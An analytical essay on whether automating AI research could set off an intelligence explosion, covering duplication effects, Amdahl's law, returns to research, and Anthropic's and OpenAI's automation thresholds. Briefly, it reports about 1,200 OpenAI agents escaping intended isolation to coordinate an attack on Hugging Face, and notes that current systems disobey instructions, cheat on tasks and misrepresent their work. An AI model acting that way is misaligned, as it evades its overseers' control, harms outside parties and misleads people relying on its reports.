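The pattern also broke down in the late twentieth century, when population growth slowed. In 1960, three engineers extended the earlier trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. This singular growth ended because people eventually had fewer children as they became richer. Machines have no such tendency, since a developer that makes its models cheaper to run can immediately use the savings to run more of them.

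Kremer's evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that more minds speed up invention. But it comes from whole populations spread across continents and working on different problems over thousands of years. Those conditions are very different from those of a company running 100,000 copies of one model on one research programme.

### The duplication effect

Researchers who work at the same time sometimes try the same idea or have to wait for one another's results. Economists represent the resulting loss with an exponent, λ, called the duplication effect here. If research effort grows by a factor of *x*, output grows by a factor of *x*^λ. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. When λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the output.

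Suppose an organisation replaces 1,000 researchers, who each work 2,000 hours a year, with 100,000 equally able copies that work all 8,760 hours of the year at ten times human speed. The people supplied 2 million hours of work a year, while the copies supply the equivalent of 8.76 billion, or 4,380 times as many. If output is proportional to hours of work raised to the power λ, it rises about 66-fold when λ is 0.5, but only about 12-fold when λ is 0.3.

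This may understate the gain from speed. Speeding up a researcher doesn't add another person who might repeat someone else's work, so duplication should mainly reduce the gain from having more researchers. The example has 100 times as many workers, each supplying 43.8 times as many hours. If λ applies only to the number of workers, output rises 438-fold when λ is 0.5 and about 174-fold when it is 0.3. The gain from speed would be smaller wherever fast researchers had to wait for experiments or time on shared computers. Still, when there is duplication, a given number of working hours produces more if it comes from a few fast researchers than from many slow ones.

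Chan and colleagues suggest that the number and speed of researchers matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. The size of the slowdown depends on λ, the exponent that relates research effort to output. With a tenth of the effort, output would fall to about a third of its current level if λ is 0.5, and to about half if λ is 0.3.

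The measured values of λ are surprisingly high. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three subfields of AI research and got a λ of 1.40, which means that ten times as many researchers would produce 25 times as much. Duplicated research alone would keep λ at or below 1, but a larger workforce may have benefits that outweigh it, such as more specialisation and more contact between people with ideas. Kremer discusses this possibility, and one of his calculations for the whole population gives an exponent of 1.2.

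The estimate could also be wrong because the number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. It also measures research effort by counting the people who published papers in a subfield, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Applying 1.40 to the example would turn 4,380 times the effort into about 125,000 times the output, which is very hard to believe. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

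### Whether copies would repeat one another

Near-identical copies could duplicate more work than people do, because they have had the same training and may find the same ideas promising. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth trying and 1,000 researchers who each pick one. If they pick independently and at random, they will try about 632 different ideas. If 900 of them instead choose among the same 50 favourites, and the other 100 pick at random from the remaining 950, they will try only about 145. If someone assigns each researcher a different idea, they can try all 1,000.

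Copies may therefore be worse than people at choosing independently, but easier to organise. One system could give every copy a different idea, and each copy could report its failures to all the others. Today's agents can already coordinate in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, set up a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that copies can work together, but it is little help in judging whether they would have a wide range of research ideas.

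There is little evidence from research itself on how much machines would duplicate one another's work. The λ of 1.40 comes from human authors, so it can't settle the question. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. That one paper does not show that a thousand copies of the system would produce a thousand different papers. In OpenAI's own research, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Much of the variety in that research may therefore still come from people.

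Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Copies with that ability could skip many dead ends. But if they all relied on the same judgement, they would all skip a good idea if that judgement wrongly rejected it. Running several different models, or telling copies to pursue ideas that look unpromising, might help.

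### What the copies would still lack

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a copy that spends a week solving a difficult problem does not become permanently better at such problems, the way people do throughout their careers. It can leave notes for other copies, but they have to read them, much as people do. Hinton's averaging would let thousands of copies share their experience directly, but only if each could first turn its experience into useful changes to its weights.

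Developers can improve a model repeatedly after its initial training, including with records of earlier work, but the model then learns in batches, when the developer decides. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed explain that they want agents that keep learning from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable", but he has an interest in saying so because he and Javed have founded a company to build such agents.

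Copying AI systems would be much more valuable if they could learn on the job. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of digital workers could do this and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Copies that can't learn this way start with extensive knowledge but gain little lasting experience.

Reliability also limits how many copies are useful. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Copies inherit these faults along with the skills, so a copy checking another's work may miss a mistake that it would have made itself.

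AI agents still often need people to step in during long tasks. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each agent took up an hour of a researcher's eight-hour day, a researcher could supervise only eight agents, even if the company had enough computers to run millions.

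## The point at which machines invent as fast as people

A researcher who spends an hour a day on each of eight agents is still doing part of the agents' work. People disagree about how small that part must become before machines count as matching human inventors. They also disagree about whether to compare one machine with one person, all machines with all researchers, or the work machines put into building their successors with the work people put in.

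### Five places to draw the line

Good's definition is the strictest. His ultraintelligent machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so a machine that was worse than the best person at even one, such as topology or comedy, would not qualify. This is more than the argument for an explosion requires, because a machine can design better machines without being good at comedy. Good's definition also leaves out speed. A machine that took thirty years to design a better chip than any engineer could would arguably qualify, but it would change very little.

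Under another definition, machines match people when all the machines together invent as fast as all human researchers do, even if no single machine is brilliant. The obvious test is to have the researchers stop work and see whether the machines keep up the old pace. No company is likely to try this, and watching people and machines work together won't show how much each contributes. If people choose the experiments and machines carry them out, the research stops when either side leaves, so the results can't be divided between them. The comparison also has to specify a date for the human researchers, because those who use AI get more done than those who don't. Machines working alone could match the researchers of 2020 and still fall behind those of 2026.

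Cunningham and colleagues use a definition called automatability, which adds the condition of equal cost and requires the AI to work autonomously. Testing for it would require giving people, machines and mixed teams the same money and the same problem, because employment figures wouldn't reveal it. They ask AI companies for this kind of data on real problems in training models, because benchmark questions differ from the actual work.

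Full automation of AI research concerns which tasks machines can do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers systems that could replace any remote worker in research and development at a leading AI company. They would formulate research questions, design experiments, and build, test and refine the next system. We would see a company produce a new model with nobody contributing to the research. The definition covers only remote workers, so it excludes people who work with their hands, such as those who install chips. Unlike automatability, it doesn't mention price. It is stricter in another way, because machines could match people's results by different methods without being able to do every task people do.

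Bostrom's threshold probably comes earliest. In *Superintelligence*, he defines the crossover as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than that of outsiders. If developers put 1,000 researcher-years of effort into a system each year, it reaches the crossover when it adds more than 1,000 of its own. Losing the people at that point would still halve the total effort. The two contributions are hard to separate. A system that writes 90% of the code for its successor hasn't necessarily done 90% of the improving, because the other 10% may contain the idea that the rest depends on.

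Machines could pass all of these thresholds except Good's and still be poor at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. An AI can often measure directly whether a change to an algorithm helped, so improving algorithms is easier to learn than work where success is hard to check.

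### Why the price belongs in the definition

Suppose a researcher costs a company $500,000 a year, and an AI system that does the same work costs $50 million a year. A company with an annual budget of $500 million can employ 1,000 people. Spending the whole budget on AI would buy the work of ten. If the company kept the people and added one AI system, it would spend 10% more and get 0.1% more research effort.

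If the AI system instead costs $5,000, the same budget buys the work of 100,000 researchers. The system is no cleverer than the expensive version, but the research workforce is 10,000 times larger. Under a definition based only on ability, the two cases would be the same.

The relevant cost is that of an improvement, which can differ greatly from the cost of an hour's work. If an AI system costs a tenth as much per attempt as a person but needs twenty attempts where the person needs one, its improvements cost twice as much, plus the cost of finding out which attempt succeeded.

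A hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about eight months to just over two years if the price of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, the range Chan and colleagues cite. That range comes from particular test tasks, though, and the price of doing original research could fall more slowly.

A developer in a hurry could start replacing people with machines before the two cost the same. A company that wants another thousand experts next month may not find them at any salary, and it might pay several times as much for machines if it can get the computers to run them. Equal cost is still a sensible place to draw the line, even though nothing special happens at exactly that point.

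### The tasks that machines can't do

Most discussions of the threshold are about machines that can do all of a researcher's work. Machines that can do only some of it help much less than one might expect.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

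1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI instantly does half the work of a 100-day project, the other 50 days remain, so the project goes only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about programs that can only partly run on many processors at once.

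| Share of the work that AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few. If the AI's own time is negligible, automating the first half of the tasks doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 98% to 99%. A company could therefore automate most of its research with modest effects, then see large effects from what looks like a small final step.

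The formula also gives a rough idea of how much automation an intelligence explosion would require. Making five years of progress in six months means going ten times as fast, so people could keep at most 10% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. If writing code took 30 of the 100 days, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast.

Automation can also create new work. Suppose AI does 90% of a 100-day project at 100 times human speed, which cuts the total to 10.9 days. If people then need five days to check the results, the project takes 15.9 days, and the speed-up falls from 9.2 times to 6.3.

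Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI systems themselves. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. Suppose training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

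1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If the two processes start out equal and AI improves only *A*₂, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process is no more efficient than before. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some parts of the system also have natural limits. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as efficient.

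### When one task can't replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, but real laboratories can substitute some tasks for others. If experiments become almost free while good judgement remains scarce, a laboratory can try a hundred rough ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, here *e*. It is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as it becomes easier to use more of one task and less of another. If people move to the remaining tasks and the laboratory always chooses the cheapest mix, then even infinitely fast AI can raise output by at most

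(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − *e*)), as long as *e* is below 1.

With *e* at 0, this is the limit from Amdahl's law. With *e* at 0.5, the limit is squared, so automating half the work could bring a 4-fold gain instead of a 2-fold one, and automating 90% could bring a 100-fold gain instead of a 10-fold one. The unautomated tasks limit the gain whenever *e* is below 1, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but there is no limit when *e* is 1 or above. The possible gain therefore depends heavily on *e*, which is hard to measure.

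*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, and the growth economist Charles Jones, applied this idea to automation across the economy. It built on William Baumol's observation that when some activities become much more productive, spending shifts towards the ones that do not. Time shifts in the same way in the 100-day project. Once AI does 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, the people's ten days make up 92% of the remaining time. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a day. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) compares the tasks that machines do badly to weak links in a chain.

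Nobody knows which tasks will be the weak links in AI research. A common suggestion is "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how strongly they would hold progress back.

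The main reply to the argument from weak links is that the share of unautomated work can shrink. In the formula for fixed proportions, halving that share doubles the ceiling, so if each halving takes less time than the last, the ceiling rises faster and faster. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that an intelligence explosion could in principle happen despite such bottlenecks if automation advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware research. This doesn't show that automation will advance that quickly.

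The disagreement is about whether some part of the work can never be automated, and how large that part is. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, a part that makes up 20% of the work would limit research to five times its old speed, so five years of progress would still take a year. A part that makes up 1% would allow a hundredfold speed-up, or a year's progress in less than four days, but this limit would still rule out singular growth. The argument from weak links is therefore much stronger against progress that becomes infinitely fast than against an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

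### What developers have written down

AI companies have set thresholds of their own to know when faster research calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version effective 8 July 2026 gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research.

One way to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy is for the company's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5". This resembles automatability, but a system could qualify while costing five times as much as the people it replaces.

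The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

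Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so one year at double the rate must also bring an 81-fold gain.

This test is harder than it sounds because, if computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Even if progress rose in proportion to research effort, Amdahl's law implies that AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work on algorithms. If duplicated effort reduced λ to 0.5, tripling the pace would take nine times the effort, and AI would have to take over almost 90% of the work.

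Anthropic has revised the wording of its AI research threshold several times. In March 2025 it separated two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. By February 2026 it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the policy and defined the new threshold in terms of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The two measures differ because doubling research effort need not double progress.

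The words "or expect" let a company declare that it has met the threshold before test results confirm it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time test results reveal faster progress, the research behind them is already over, so a company that waited for the results would act late. But outsiders find a forecast much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic relied on expected progress when it declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. However, the nonprofit evaluator METR had already judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models of 15 July had crossed it.

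OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement:

- A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have done in 2024.
- A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this could be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models that takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months.

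These levels may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

OpenAI's "High" level concerns how much help researchers receive, whereas Anthropic's doubling concerns how fast the resulting models improve. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still make progress at nearly the same pace, if the assistants speed up work that wasn't holding anyone back. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a measure of pace, but its fivefold speed-up is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up that large would require automating at least 80% of the work.

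Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its systems already improve themselves without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention.

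### Matching people and moving beyond them

Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 researchers with machines that do the same work, at the same speed and for the same money. The machines have matched human inventors, but AI progress continues at the same pace as before.

A real company would probably go on to run many more machines than it had researchers, so progress would become much faster. It would not necessarily keep accelerating. Research might jump to five times its old speed and stay there, making ten years of progress in two. It might also slow down again as the easier discoveries ran out, or speed up to ten times the old pace and then twenty.

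In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, progress can begin to speed up by itself while people still do part of the research, as long as the machines' share of the work feeds back strongly enough into further progress. An intelligence explosion depends on how the pace of progress changes as machines approach and pass the ability of human inventors, rather than on whether they have matched it.

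## Whether better machines keep producing better machines

Machines could keep designing better machines without setting off the explosion that Good took for granted, because each gain could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

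### The proportionality thesis

The example of halving gains comes from Chalmers, whose 2010 version of Good's argument has three premises. The first is that people will build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI will lead to AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human. The third is that AI+ will lead to AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises hold only if no disaster, decision to stop or other event intervenes.

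Chalmers's argument that AI would lead to AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to have a far cleverer child. AI developers can adjust their programs and training methods, so a method that reached human level would probably soon go past it.

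Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine is 10% more capable than the people who built it, and each machine can therefore build a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 73rd machine is about a thousand times as capable as those people.

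A percentage increase in intelligence means little without a scale for measuring it. Chalmers avoids this problem by showing that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, provided that enough of that ability also brings gains in something else we care about.

Chalmers acknowledges that the proportionality thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, its returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. But he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence is more likely to produce a gain of over 10% in the next generation, because small differences between people already have large effects. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person in his place would have produced nothing of importance.

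The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this comparison shows, at most, that extra intelligence brings large gains near the human level. An explosion requires it to keep bringing gains after dozens of generations. Turing also worked before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, so a very large discovery remained to be made.

Progress may not speed up even if the thesis is true. If each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, ten generations take 1,023 times as long as the first, and the result is only 2.6 times as good as the original machine.

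### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) against the idea of a mind that redesigns itself. He points out that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed anything more intelligent than itself. Civilisation does that kind of work, over many generations. Most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain less than we might expect. He also notes that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve exceptional problems.

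Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised for a particular environment. Yudkowsky answers that the average includes worlds that are mostly random noise, whereas ours is full of regularities that a good learner can exploit. Surroundings also can't fully explain intelligence, since a chimpanzee brought up among people still doesn't learn physics.

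Chollet's point about civilisation works well against a single isolated machine, but less well against automated AI research. Millions of copies that share tools, records and the scientific literature would have much of what Chollet thinks a single brain lacks. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) therefore models people, laboratories, computers and AI models as one system, and asks whether that system improves itself.

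Chollet's better argument is that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because new problems get harder and larger groups spend more time communicating. He expects self-improving AI to face the same obstacles. But as with Kurzweil's curve, this feedback has depended on human brains, which do not improve. Automating the research would replace them with machines that can, which may or may not be enough to overcome the rising difficulty.

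### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much more thinking a system gets back when it spends its thinking on improving its own thinking. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. If each improvement makes possible 0.9 further improvements of the same size, one improvement leads to nine more in total, and the process dies out. If each makes possible 1.1, every round of improvements is 10% larger than the one before.

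Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are good comes from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors developed them over a few million years. He sees no sign that each further gain required much more natural selection, as it would have if the returns to better brains were falling steeply. He also argues that the history of science makes the returns look worse than they are, because it shows the effect of adding more people with the same kind of brain rather than people with better brains.

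The evidence from evolution covers only the range from ape to human, where natural selection rather than deliberate design made the improvements. It suggests there was no barrier to greater intelligence just below the human level, but it can't show how hard it would be to make AI software a thousand times more efficient.

Thorstad is more pessimistic about the returns. He expects good ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the slowest-improving part of the process to hold back the rest. He also argues that large increases in inputs bring only modest gains in ability. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength.

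However, whether a gain looks modest depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds in a player's favour, so if the player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The same problem arises with AI models. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That is a linear return on exponential growth, as Thorstad would expect. But if we measured capability by the exponential of the score, it would grow as the 6.5th power of compute.

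Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale for capability doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. Capability only links two steps in the loop, so changing its scale makes one step look steeper and the other correspondingly flatter. Acceleration depends on how much extra research a gain in efficiency ultimately makes possible, compared with how much harder the next gain has become.

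### When progress speeds up

Forethought illustrates this contest with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If those doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last a month and a half and then about five weeks, so progress speeds up. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce.

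The standard equation for this comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is the amount added to it per unit of time, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ is the duplication effect, and β is the depletion effect, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows.

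If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same researchers add a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

Now let AI supply all the labour. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is a fixed amount of computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives

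d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is less than β. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is about 0.67 and each doubling takes about 23% longer. The table shows the results for both cases if the first doubling takes six months.

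| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses *r* differently, for the exponent on *A*, which here is 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values differ. Ord's *r* would be 1.2 in the first column and 0.7 in the last.

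Computing power affects how fast research goes but not whether it accelerates. With λ at 0.6, doubling *C* makes research about 1.5 times as fast from the start, but a slowing process still slows. Burtsev finds the same in a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI's self-improvement is self-sustaining, because large budgets may be the cause. A self-sustaining process can also begin too slowly for anyone to notice.

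In the equation, when *r* is near 1, the pace of growth drifts slowly rather than stopping suddenly or exploding. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this kind of feedback should either die out or explode, and that only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. That is true of perfectly steady growth, which requires *r* to be exactly 1. Over the first two or three doublings, the outer columns of the table would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

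Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but five doublings still fit into ten months and make the software about 32 times as efficient. Forethought estimates that without such automation, efficiency would double every six months, so the same gain would take two and a half years. The extra speed comes from the initial jump in the number of researchers, and it fades.

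### More than one loop

The equation assumes that AI does all the research and that only one kind of feedback matters. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. λ is an elasticity, and it equals 0.6 if 1% more researchers produce 0.6% more improvements.

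The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, add the results for all the loops, and compare the total with 1. Jones's equation has one loop, with strength 1 − β, in which existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find. AI that does research adds a second loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves software further.

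If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.4, the first loop has a strength of 0.6. Under full automation, 1% more efficient software supplies 1% more research labour, which produces 0.6% more improvements, so the second loop also has a strength of 0.6. The total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. If people still do much of the work, 1% more efficient software might raise total research effort by only 0.5%. The second loop then has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and progress slows down.

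In this example, progress starts to accelerate once a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by more than two-thirds of 1%. In general, the threshold is 1/*r*. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for acceleration while AI contributes only a little, but if *r* is well above 1, acceleration could begin before machines do everything. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the feedback below this threshold.

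Adding up loops in this way works when software is the only thing that accumulates. AI companies also accumulate computers and data, which they can buy with the revenue from better models, so they need a more complicated version of the rule. Weak loops can still combine into a strong one, and Burtsev shows that this could happen between laboratories. Suppose an improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at a rival that learns from it, and the same holds in the other direction. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two.

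### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can yet measure *r* for fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from past human research. If a field grows at a steady percentage rate, the equation implies that *r* equals the growth rate of its output divided by the growth rate of its research effort. For example, if a technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles, *r* is 2.

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and skilled workers' wages. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity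 also fell in agriculture and medicine, and for the United States economy as a whole it had fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

These results show that ideas get harder to find, and sceptics often cite them against an intelligence explosion. But they don't show that *r* is below 1, because a field can need far more researchers than before and still have an *r* well above 1. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of about 5. For the whole economy, *r* is about a third. Both numbers count spending on equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone would be lower.

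For AI, Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The estimates compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
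| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, each of which might double *r*. Forethought allows for both and makes a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the second lowers the bottom of the range below the threshold.

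Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

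Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using data on spending at OpenAI. They have staff growing about 2.3-fold a year, computing power about 3.7-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. This gives an *r* of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues, using similar data, take it to be about 1.

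Small changes in these inputs push the result across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research effort triple every year. They also cite one estimate that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1, and another that it grows 2.5-fold at the largest scale, which would lower *r* to about 0.8.

Another problem with the method based on spending is that it measures what happens when labour and computing power grow together, whereas the condition for a software explosion concerns labour growing alone. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Counting only labour's one-third share of the effect cuts *r* to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

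Chan and colleagues leave such bottlenecks out of their projection. They combine their average λ of 1.40 with an average β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. By then, the software is roughly 370 times as efficient as at the start.

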